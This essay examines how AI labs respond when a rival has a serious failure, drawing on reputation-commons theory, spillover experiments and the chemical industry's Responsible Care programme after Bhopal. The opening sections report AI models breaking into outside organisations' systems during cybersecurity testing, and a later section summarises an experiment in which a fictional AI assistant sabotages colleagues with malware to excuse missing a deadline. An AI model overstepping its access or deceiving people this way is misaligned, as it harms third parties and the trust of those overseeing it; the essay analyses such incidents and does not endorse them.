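# How AI labs respond when a rival has a serious failure: defending, disowning and shared safety norms

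## Why one lab's failure is a problem for its rivals

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). Nine days later, its rival Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In it, Anthropic commended OpenAI for its report and admitted three break-ins by its own models, which it called "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's incident.

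Both companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google, Meta and xAI are others. Although these labs compete for customers, staff and capital, a serious failure at one often isn't good news for the rest, because outsiders seldom judge one lab entirely apart from the others. Rivals' reactions also affect safety norms, the practices that firms expect of one another whether or not the law requires them, such as publishing test results before a release. When no law requires a practice, whether firms keep to it depends a good deal on how the others respond when one of them doesn't.

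### The reputation commons

In 2002, the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described the underlying problem as a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and nobody controls. Each user keeps the gain from overusing it, while all of them share the loss. In this case, the resource is outsiders' good opinion of an industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King explain that a reputation commons exists when one firm's actions change what observers think of another. The harm that passes from the failing firm to the others is called spillover.

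Outsiders judge firms in an industry together because the firms sell close substitutes and tend to make them in similar ways, so news about one is some evidence about the rest. Outsiders also lack the access and expertise to tell a careful firm from a careless one, and finding out may not be worth the effort. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, add a psychological reason: people give extreme events too much weight when they form an impression of a group. If two labs test their models in the same way, a break-in at one is real evidence about the other, so it is reasonable to think less of both, but not if the only reason is that the break-in made a vivid story.

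Firms can be punished together even when nobody thinks they are all at fault. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup. Regulators also find it easier to administer one rule for a whole industry than a separate rule for each firm. Activists usually know less than regulators and may pick a target more or less arbitrarily, which puts every firm at risk.

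The size of the spillover depends partly on how well people think they understand the technology. Barnett and King cite the risk researchers Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who observed that a train wreck with many deaths may cause little social disturbance because trains are familiar. A small accident at a nuclear waste repository or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal of disturbance if people see it as a sign of worse to come. Frontier AI is surely more like the laboratory than the train in this respect. A major crisis can also make people judge later, smaller events more harshly. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that his firm now had to "live with the sins of our brothers".

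Firms can respond in two broad ways. They can make it easier for outsiders to tell them apart, so that outsiders can punish only the offender. They can also raise standards across the industry, so that there are fewer failures to harm them all.

Distinguishing oneself is harder than it sounds. Suppose careful firms form a club and hope that outsiders will treat membership as a mark of quality. Barnett and King list what this requires:

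- Weak firms must find it too costly to join.
- Strong firms must find it worth the cost.
- Somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance.
- Outsiders must have some way to reward or punish firms one at a time.

A firm that raises its standards alone can still be hurt by its industry's reputation. Yue and Ingram point to Nike, Gap and Starbucks, which suffered from public anger at labour practices in their industries although they offered better conditions than their peers. High standards can even make a firm a target, since activists may expect it to give in more easily.

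Raising everyone's standard is difficult because the firms closest to each other in reputation are usually the fiercest competitors. After investigators exposed a sweatshop in El Monte, California, in 1995, some clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops. Their competitors suspected "backroom competition" and the efforts failed. Firms are also tempted to free-ride, since each enjoys the industry's good name whether or not it helps maintain it. And an industry can protect its name without improving anything, by lobbying together or agreeing on a reassuring message, which may look much like reform to outsiders.

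Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, argue that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good. In the standard theory, the supply of such a good equals the smallest contribution that anyone makes, as a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. With $r_i$ for the safety record of firm $i$, the industry's reputation is

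$$R = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n).$$

Taken literally, this means that however careful a lab becomes, it gains shared reputation only if the weakest lab improves. That gives a careful lab a reason to help the weakest lab or to press it hard, though the formula doesn't show which works better. A real industry's reputation is surely not a pure minimum, but the closer it comes to one, the less a good record protects the lab that earned it.

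Firms can switch between the two approaches over time. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, followed forestry and salmon farming in British Columbia through more than two decades of environmental protest, using 86 interviews and about 6,000 newspaper articles. The forest companies first paid jointly for a $1 million advertising campaign, then founded a second industry association to defend them and denounce their critics. Some forest companies began to depart from the common line in 1998, and some salmon farming companies did the same in 2003. Earlier research had attributed such departures to the wish for a competitive edge. Winn and colleagues found that firms also broke ranks to ensure their own survival. Firms may therefore be least likely to stand together when they are under the most pressure.

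### How the harm reaches a rival

The most diffuse way one lab's failure can affect its rivals is through public trust. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put it next to OpenAI's and wrote, "This is turning into something of a pattern," treating the two companies' separate faults as one story. The companies appear to take this risk seriously. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would-be investors about AI backlash*, the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale was to name the public outcry over AI and data centres as a key risk, and that outcry extends well beyond any one lab.

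It is uncertain whether a lab's failure gains or loses customers for its rivals. A business that drops one lab after a failure may sign with another, or it may postpone its plans to use AI at all. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers as ways safety risk can hurt investors. An older finding from the car industry is a reason not to assume that rivals gain. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, in which a recall by Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more in market value than it cost the company recalling its cars.

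Jarrell and Peltzman also found that a drug recall by one manufacturer lowered a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent. Another study put the loss to makers of over-the-counter medicines at $4.06 billion after somebody poisoned packages of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982. These figures show that investors mark rivals down, but not why. As Barnett and King acknowledge, shareholders may expect new rules, lower demand, or the discovery of the same fault elsewhere. The evidence on investors in AI labs is weaker. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, predicts that bad news in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus will have "immediate read-through for the other", but the note concerns finances, not safety. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus of xAI's owner, includes the standard warning that adverse events in the broader industry could limit its access to capital.

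Regulators can impose the most lasting burden, because a rule written after one firm's failure usually binds the others too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in had led to fresh calls for curbs on "the technology", which go further than curbs on OpenAI alone. A lab might still benefit from a rule that it already meets and its competitor does not.

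### What a rival can do

A lab can defend the one that failed, either by supporting it publicly or by arguing that the failure could have happened to anyone. This may earn the defender similar treatment later, and it discourages outsiders from treating an honest mistake as a scandal. But the defender risks its own reputation before it knows the facts. And if the failure could have happened to any lab, that is also a strong argument for regulating all of them.

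Silence has the fewest immediate drawbacks. It keeps the lab's name out of the news and leaves it free to speak later, when it knows more. But it does nothing to correct outsiders who already treat the labs as one. It is also hard to interpret, since a silent lab may be cautious, uninterested, or busy searching its own records. Even confirming that a lab was silent is difficult, because not finding a statement does not prove that nobody made one.

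Disowning means publicly presenting the failure as the rival's own fault and untypical of the industry. A lab that does this convincingly avoids some of the spillover and may win customers. But disowning also invites people to check whether the lab's own practice is any better, and it gives the rival a reason to disown the lab's failures in turn.

Anthropic's statement in July falls between these. A lab that praises a rival's disclosure while stressing the differences makes it a little more rewarding for the next company to disclose a failure, and still protects its own reputation. But the lab chooses which differences to stress. Anthropic listed four, and all of them made its own case look less serious. One was that its models had used an open internet connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw. All four may be accurate, but a reader would still want someone else to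 make the comparison.

Finally, a lab can help find out what went wrong by lending staff or comparing records. This takes the most effort and may reveal to a competitor how the helper's own tests work, but the helper learns about the fault early enough to look for it in its own systems. Pressing the failing lab for facts takes less effort. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after the break-in, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the AI startup Thinking Machines, called on OpenAI to release a detailed transcript. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that the whole industry should get ready "for this to happen more". Companies that expect more break-ins could use the details to prepare.

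### When disowning pays: an illustration

In an invented example, a failure at lab A causes the industry to lose 100 in total, and lab B bears 30% of that, or 30. If B disowns A, it avoids half of its loss, or 15. But if B has the same flaw and it comes to light after B has blamed A, B loses a further 50 because it looks hypocritical as well as careless.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that B has the flaw. The expected cost of exposure is 0.4 × 50 = 20, which is more than the 15 that B would save, so disowning does not pay. At a 20% chance the expected cost is 0.2 × 50 = 10 and disowning pays, with 5 to spare. In general B gains by disowning when

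$$p \times C > S$$

is false, where $p$ is the chance of a shared flaw, $C$ the cost of exposure and $S$ the saving. With these numbers the answer flips at 30%.

B can search its own records for the flaw instead of guessing at $p$. Suppose the search is reliable, and B disowns A only if it finds no flaw. At a 40% chance of a flaw, this is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, compared with zero for staying silent. At 20%, it is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12, compared with 5 for disowning A straight away. So even a lab that would gain from blaming its rival at once does better to check first, if searching lowers its payoff by less than 7. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs before it spoke, and found three incidents of its own.

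The example treats the saving and the chance of a shared flaw as separate numbers, but both depend on how alike the labs are. Outsiders lump together labs that build and test their models in similar ways, and those labs are also the most likely to share a fault. As labs become more alike, both the temptation to disown a rival and the danger of doing so will tend to increase.

The example also assumes that any flaw in B will come to light. If only half of such flaws do, the expected loss at a 40% chance of a flaw falls from 20 to 10, and B again gains by disowning its rival. A lab can therefore blame others most safely when nobody can inspect it, and once it has blamed a rival, it has a new reason to keep inspectors out.

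### Two views of blame

B's calculation leaves out how its choice affects everyone else, and in particular the safety norms that all the labs rely on. There are two opposing arguments about this effect.

One argument is that safety norms last only if firms that break them are publicly blamed. Skipping a safety practice saves time and money, and if nobody objects, other firms learn that they can skip it without consequence. Yue and Ingram hold that self-regulation can overcome free-riding if it includes effective sanctions and the power to exclude. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports a similar view from Andrew King, who thinks that such schemes need credible sanctions and outside verification, and that stakeholders must "punish ineffective ones". But in many industries antitrust law prevents a central body from punishing its members, which leaves public criticism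 as one of the few penalties available. Rivals are unusually well placed to criticise because they understand the technology and can recognise when a test is missing. If they keep quiet, customers and regulators may never learn that a safety practice was skipped.

The opposing argument is that blame makes a common fault look like one firm's recklessness. Once everybody agrees that A failed because it is reckless, the other labs don't have much reason to look for the same weakness in their own work. And if A suffered because it disclosed the failure, they learn to disclose less. Engineers try to avoid this with blameless postmortems, in which reviewers ask what allowed an accident to happen, not who deserves punishment. Anthropic invoked that culture in July for its own failures and those of a testing partner, but not for OpenAI's. Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents if OpenAI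 had kept its break-in quiet. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

The first view would be supported if a lab dropped a safety practice, drew criticism from its rivals, and restored the practice before any regulator forced it to. The support would be stronger if other labs that had been tempted to drop the practice then kept it. The second view would be supported if rivals blamed a fault on one company's recklessness and the same fault later turned up in their own systems, or if labs began to report failures later and in less detail after seeing another company blamed. Both tests are hard to apply because regulators and journalists usually press the failing company at the same time as its rivals do, and a lab that changes course rarely explains which of them persuaded it.

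The two arguments conflict less if the effect of blame depends on its target. Criticism might deter a company from skipping a test. A break-in that surprised the people running a test is harder to deter, and punishing the company that reports it may mainly discourage reporting. But outsiders often cannot tell which kind of failure they are looking at. Barnett and King avoid the word "accident" because an event that nobody intended can still reveal a manager's decision to spend too little on safety.

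## What experiments show about how blame spreads between firms

Experiments can reveal more than share prices about why one firm's failure hurts another. Researchers give randomly assigned groups different accounts of a failure, then ask them about someone who had no part in it.

### From one AI system to all of them

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two such experiments, both run in the United States. In the first, 720 people read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. The assistant was a chatbot for about half of the participants and a human for the rest. In one version of the story, the assistant downloaded malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues' work suffered. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant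 was to behave immorally, for example by doing something illegal after an authority figure had told it not to. They also rated assistants of the same kind in general.

In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people rated two groups, all AIs and all humans, on how likely each was to behave immorally. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means more likely.

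| Group | After a neutral act by one member | After a harmful act by one member |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Sabotage by one assistant made people think worse of all such assistants, and the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In the second experiment, Ezal's sabotage harmed the reputation of AIs in general but not of humans in general. Opinions of AIs in general shifted about two-fifths as much as opinions of Ezal itself. People also became less inclined to think AIs deserve moral concern.

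The "double standard" refers to how far opinion moved. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people still thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans vary. They did not test this explanation, and they changed several things between the two experiments, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

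These experiments measure spillover between AI systems, not between companies. Participants never rated a developer, and someone could come to distrust every chatbot while still holding only one lab responsible. The story they read was also about deliberate sabotage, which is worse than most failures a lab would have to explain. Participants answered right after reading it, so the effect might be weaker a month later.

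### From one failed algorithm to the next

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, came a little closer to the situation of rival labs by asking about systems that different organisations use. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample that read a story about social security, and in a sample of people with a background in computing or high technology.

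These results alone could just mean that people expect more mistakes from algorithms than from people, since there was no comparison group that hadn't read about a failure. Two later studies make this explanation less likely. In one, all 502 participants first learned that 35 to 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate on average. The gap remained, and most of it was associated with a belief that algorithms resemble one another more than people do. Participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference.

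In the other study, some of the 403 participants read that each state's algorithm came from a different contractor and that the algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the expected failure rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. A general dislike of algorithms would not explain such a large drop. Human oversight had a similar effect in a further study, where the rating was 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help and 5.39 when the algorithm would decide alone.

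This is encouraging for a lab whose rival has failed, because people may stop holding the failure against it if it can explain how its systems differ. But the researchers in the experiment stated the difference as a plain fact, whereas a lab would be stating it in its own interest. I also worry more that people might believe such a statement than that they might doubt it.

 Participants accepted the claim without any evidence, so the same claim might work just as well for a lab whose systems share the fault.

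Longoni and colleagues also told 299 people about wrongly calculated unemployment benefits and blamed an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants mostly attributed the brand's failure to human decisions, and Longoni and colleagues think this is why it affected their view of other brands less.

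If that is right, the way people describe an AI lab's failure could greatly affect how much blame spreads to other labs. "A model broke into another company" directs attention to AI models, which every lab makes, while "A company left its test connected to the internet" directs attention to one company's staff. Both descriptions can be true of the same incident. A rival that wants to limit the spillover has a reason to prefer the second, but the lab that failed may prefer the first.

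### When a scandal reaches a competitor

Marketing researchers have studied spillover between companies for longer. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments. Its explanation is that a scandal spreads to a competitor only when people think of the competitor on hearing about the scandal and treat the scandal as evidence about it. According to Longoni and colleagues' summary of the findings, a scandal spreads if the company is typical of its category, or if the scandal concerns something typical of the category. For example, a scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat can lower people's opinion of Wendy's, which also sells hamburgers.

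By this reasoning, if a leading lab's model carried out a break-in, blame should spread easily to other leading labs. Blame for a dispute over one lab's office lease should not spread, because the dispute is not evidence about other labs' models.

Most evidence from real markets indicates that similar firms suffer together. Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve found that after a series of scandals at one firm, similar firms that had done nothing wrong lost more of their exchange partners (described in Paruchuri and Misangyi, 2015). In *Managing the Message*, a study of American toy recalls from 1998 to 2007, Zavyalova, Pfarrer, Reger and colleagues (2012) found that a company's press coverage became less positive when others in its industry recalled products. In research on car recalls, Borah and Tellis estimated that a 1 percent rise in concerns about a rival's model cost a carmaker $3.8 million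 a month in sales (reported by the American Marketing Association, 2017).

The evidence is less clear on whether large or small firms do the most damage to others. Borah and Tellis found that negative talk spread most from dominant brands, and between brands from the same country. But Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment in which a fictional outbreak at a lesser-known chain put people off both its well-known and its lesser-known competitors. An outbreak at a famous chain such as McDonald's hurt its direct competitor but had little effect on lesser-known chains. Borah and Tellis measured online talk and sales, while the restaurant experiment measured people's stated intentions, which may explain part of the disagreement. If the restaurant result carries over to AI, the leading labs should worry about small developers'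 failures as well as each other's.

Rivals sometimes gain from a company's failure. *Competitive Effects of Rival Firms' Negative Tax News* used records of shoppers' purchases and found that after a severe negative story about a company's taxes, its sales fell by 8.3 percent and those of unaffected competitors rose by 8.2 percent. Roehm and Tybout's account can explain this, since one company's tax affairs are weak evidence about another's, and shoppers can easily switch. In 2015, practices that set the restaurant chain Chipotle apart led to an E. coli outbreak there. The reputation of nearby Mexican restaurants improved, but only while people still had the outbreak in mind.

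### Why an unprompted denial can backfire

Roehm and Tybout also tested what a competitor should say. Arway (2019), in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*, describes their experiment about a pollution scandal at the shoe company Nike and its effect on Reebok, a close competitor. People prompted to consider how the two companies differed thought Reebok less likely to be involved in such a scandal. A denial helped Reebok if people already suspected it, but hurt it if they did not.

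A denial probably causes spillover by meeting both of the conditions for it. Somebody who hears that Nike has polluted a river thinks only of Nike. If Reebok then announces that it doesn't pollute rivers, this person starts thinking about the two companies together, which meets the first condition. People also tend to assume that a company has a reason for what it says, and the obvious reason to deny something is that somebody suspects it. So the denial suggests that the scandal might be relevant to Reebok, which meets the second condition, and Reebok offers only its own word against this new suspicion.

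Someone who already suspected Reebok has gone through these steps without being prompted by a denial, so the denial can add little suspicion and may remove some.

A false rumour once linked Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, with Satan worship. Even people who never believed it might keep remembering it whenever they thought about the company, if only as the thought that Procter & Gamble does not support Satan worship. Similarly, an AI lab that announces that its models have never broken into a hospital could lead people to associate it with such break-ins.

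These responses are hard to judge outside an experiment, as a 2009 case shows. Salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America led to a large recall, and sales of jarred peanut butter fell even though it was not recalled. According to Arway, Peter Pan advertised the changes it had made since its own contamination in 2007 and lost 45 percent of its sales, while Skippy stayed quiet and lost 54 percent. This fits the advice to speak once spillover has begun, but the comparison covers only two brands with different histories, and both lost around half of their sales.

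### One firm's fault or the industry's

A failing firm's closest competitor is the one people most readily suspect, but also the one customers can most easily switch to, so similarity alone does not determine whether a rival suffers or benefits. Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, therefore looked at whether people see the cause of a failure as particular to one firm or as a problem across its industry. They ran two experiments, one on a crisis about a company's integrity and one on a crisis about its competence.

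In both, spillover was stronger when people saw the cause as systemic. They were more likely to see it that way if similar crises were common in the industry, and less likely if the failing company had a history of crises. Similarly, people are more likely to blame traffic when half a class arrives late than when one student does, especially a student who is late every week.

A first failure at a lab with a good record may therefore harm its rivals more than another failure at a lab with a bad one, because people cannot so easily attribute it to the lab's character. Disclosure may also spread blame. When Anthropic reported its own break-ins soon after OpenAI's, it gave outsiders better information but also a reason to think the problem was common. In this case they would have been right to think so, and the spread of blame may push firms that share a fault to fix it.

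Chang and Rim also mention a 2018 outbreak of E. coli in romaine lettuce. Shoppers avoided other leafy greens until investigators traced the source to particular regions. A rival that helps find the cause of a failure might therefore limit the spillover more than one that only says it is different, provided the cause is confined to the firm that failed.

### Which firms defend their field

The evidence so far concerns how the public reacts. In *Mass Media and Massive Failures*, Desai (2011) instead studied how other organisations respond when a failure brings scrutiny to their whole field. He found that their efforts to defend the field's activities depended on their similarity to the organisation that had failed and on outsiders' attention to related issues across the field.

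It makes sense that similarity and outside attention would both matter. An organisation with little in common with the one that failed can often leave the defence to others. A similar one has more to lose if outsiders turn against a practice they share, but defending that practice is also riskier for it, because doing so draws attention to its own use of it. When few people are watching, a defence may alert them to a problem they had not noticed. Under heavy scrutiny, the organisation has less to gain from keeping quiet.

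Desai's work therefore suggests that a lab may defend a rival to protect a practice it also relies on, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and not simply out of generosity.

### Silence, denial and defence

These results favour staying silent about a rival lab's failure for as long as outsiders blame only the rival. A lab can check this by asking its customers or by watching what questions journalists ask it. Borah and Tellis likewise advise firms to avoid comparisons as soon as a similar rival has a recall.

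Frontier labs may not be in this position for long. Studies by Manoli et al. and Longoni et al. found that people generalise from one AI system to others without prompting, so they may suspect a lab before it has said anything. A denial is then less likely to backfire. The experiments suggest that the denial should explain a relevant difference, such as a test environment with no internet connection or a person who approves each risky step. It should also be true, since a lab that turns out to share the fault would suffer the loss from exposure in the earlier payoff example.

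Defending the rival looks like the most damaging choice for the defender's own reputation. Arguing that a failure could have happened to anyone implies that its cause is systemic, and Chang and Rim found that this belief drives spillover. Praising the rival's good record may not be much safer, because a clean history also makes a failure look less like one company's fault. A lab that wants to support a rival at the least risk to itself should probably praise something specific that the rival did well, such as reporting the failure promptly, and say nothing about how likely the failure was elsewhere.

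These predictions apply results about shoes, restaurants and benefit offices to AI companies. In a more direct test, researchers would tell people about a break-in by one named lab's model, ask whether they still trusted another lab, and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't read about a break-in. Different groups could then read a denial, a defence or nothing from the second lab. Business customers and officials would be worth including alongside the general public, because they know more about the differences between labs and their decisions affect the labs more. A defence that reduces public trust in a lab might still be worthwhile if it persuades officials not to ban a useful kind of test, or makes the next lab more willing to report a failure.

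## Chemical makers after the Bhopal disaster

In 1984 the chemical industry had to deal with a failure by one of its members that was far worse than any AI lab's so far. On December 3, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. According to Barnett and King, the leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more, making it the deadliest industrial accident on record.

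Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but others in the industry said much the same. Ronald Lang, who ran a trade association of organic chemical makers, said Bhopal had drawn attention to "the possibility of catastrophe", which nobody had adequately addressed before. Dave Buzelli, a vice president at Dow Chemical, later called Bhopal a "wake-up call". He recalled that even if Dow had the best safety record in the world, another company's accident would still hurt it.

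The remarks that Barnett and King collected neither disown Union Carbide nor quite defend it. Buzelli, for example, suggested that Dow would suffer from a rival's accident, but not that Dow might have had the same one. Barnett and King chose the remarks to illustrate a shared reputation, though, so other managers may have been less generous.

A chemical company that wanted to disown Union Carbide would have struggled to find an audience that could tell the two apart. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. In the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry as a whole. Insurers also drew few distinctions. One broker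 said Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", and they used it to refuse even chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public.

### A promise without inspectors

The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme in which chemical companies promise to follow common rules on safety and pollution. It began under the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association. According to a case study in *Voluntary Codes*, many other countries' versions are less rigorous than Canada's, and many national associations let companies be members without taking part in the programme.

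The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, started a community outreach and emergency planning programme in 1985. It adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership the next year. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, say the association wanted to improve the industry's image and expected tougher regulation because Union Carbide had had another leak, at Institute, West Virginia. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, but any company could avoid Responsible Care by staying out of the association.

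Members signed up to ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbours, pollution prevention, the safety of chemical processes, employees' health, distribution, and "product stewardship", meaning responsibility for a product after it leaves the plant. They specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

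Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. There was no deadline at first. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that only a consultant the association hired to total the members' results knew how any one company was doing. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties the association could impose, and the association depended on members' dues.

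Outsiders who tried to check for themselves often could not get the information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a 1992 test in which a consumer organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only 25 percent of plants were willing and able to share the information.

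### Why heavy polluters joined

When nobody checks whether members keep their promises, a voluntary scheme tends to suffer from adverse selection, in which weak performers join because membership hides their weakness. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a heavy polluter, which has a lot to hide, and 6 to a cleaner company. Dues cost 3. Following the codes properly would cost the polluter 12 and the cleaner company 2.

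If nobody checks whether members follow the codes, the polluter pays only its dues and gains 7. The cleaner company, which follows the codes, gains 1, so the polluter has the stronger reason to join. If an auditor checks, the polluter would have to pay 15 for something worth 10, so it stays out. Companies that join in good faith may also relax once membership has reduced the pressure on them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

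King and Lenox tested for both problems with data on about 1,500 firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox took the 246 chemicals that stayed on the list throughout, gave more weight to the more toxic ones, and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. A plant's relative emissions are

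$$RE = E - E^*,$$

where $E$ is what the plant released and $E^*$ is what one would expect from a plant like it. A positive number means that it is dirtier than its peers. This matters because a large pesticide factory will release more than a small soap factory however well its managers run it.

Companies with higher relative emissions and companies in dirtier lines of business were more likely to be members when the programme began. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. So the programme attracted companies that wanted to protect their reputation as well as companies that needed protection from criticism.

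The polluters may have joined in good faith, to learn how to pollute less. If so, members should have improved faster than other companies, but King and Lenox found no sign that they did. In their simpler analysis, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was about a ninth of the usual spread in yearly improvement. When they looked at how companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members therefore probably improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly.

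Emissions across the industry nearly halved in these years, but Responsible Care members don't seem to have led the decline. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it, which would mean it did most to clean up the companies that never joined.

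Members may have looked more polluting in these figures because they measured their releases more carefully. Companies that joined or left after 1990 were also much like the existing members, so the programme did not go into the spiral that theory predicts, in which many weak companies join and strong ones leave to protect their reputations.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and reached a harsher conclusion. Dirtier companies tended to join the programme, so simply comparing members with non-members would make its effect look worse than it was. To get around this, they predicted each company's membership from facts that should not affect pollution at the plant in question, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's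 toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this amounts to losing nearly four years of progress. The estimate relies on the assumption that those characteristics don't affect the plant's own pollution, but a company's plants may well share the same habits.

### Pressure from peers and from customers

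Some scholars had expected members to make each other comply without formal penalties. The association held thousands of meetings at which leading companies could identify those that lagged and press them to improve, and it considered embarrassment its most effective tool. This is close to the argument that safety norms last only if rivals criticise those who break them, but here the criticism was private.

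Responsible Care was a weak test of that argument before 1996, because members had no systematic way to learn which companies were lagging. That year the board began to disclose the names of lagging companies to one of its committees, whose members and staff then urged those companies to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they show little about whether peer pressure works once members know which companies are lagging.

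Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, draws on the Responsible Care studies, including one he did with Nash that compares Responsible Care with other trade associations' programmes. Like King, he thinks such programmes need explicit penalties. He also recognises that penalties are rare because a company that dislikes a punishment can leave.

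Chemical distributors, which store and deliver what manufacturers make, did punish their own. Their association set up a similar programme in 1991 and expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside reviewer. It expelled nine more after voting in 1998 to require on-site inspections, but it never published the names of the companies it expelled.

Nash traces this strictness to the distributors' suppliers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and distributors were tired of facing a different inspection from each manufacturer. A single audit through the association saved them trouble. A distributor that quit the association would probably still have faced the manufacturers' inspectors. Frontier labs have no such power over their rivals, so the nearest equivalent would be large business customers that refused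 to buy from a lab without an outside inspection.

### What happened to share prices

Although members did not pollute less, the programme seems to have done a good deal for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and their effect on 735 firms with chemical operations. They left out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. For each firm they calculated an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain:

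$$AR = R - (a + bR_m).$$

Here $R$ is the share's actual return, $R_m$ is the market's return, and $a$ and $b$ describe how the share usually moves with the market. If a share that usually matches the market falls by 0.1 percent on a day when the market rises by 1 percent, its abnormal return is −1.1 percent. Barnett and King added up the abnormal returns over the five days after each accident.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of the Responsible Care programme, it cost them about 1.1 percent, not far below the 1.4 percent that the firm responsible for an average accident lost over the whole period. After the programme began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

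The rise after Bhopal is less certain than it looks from these figures, because only 4 percent of the observations date from before the disaster. The later fall rests on more data, but many other things changed in the 1990s. Barnett and King tested whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal and found no significant effect of time.

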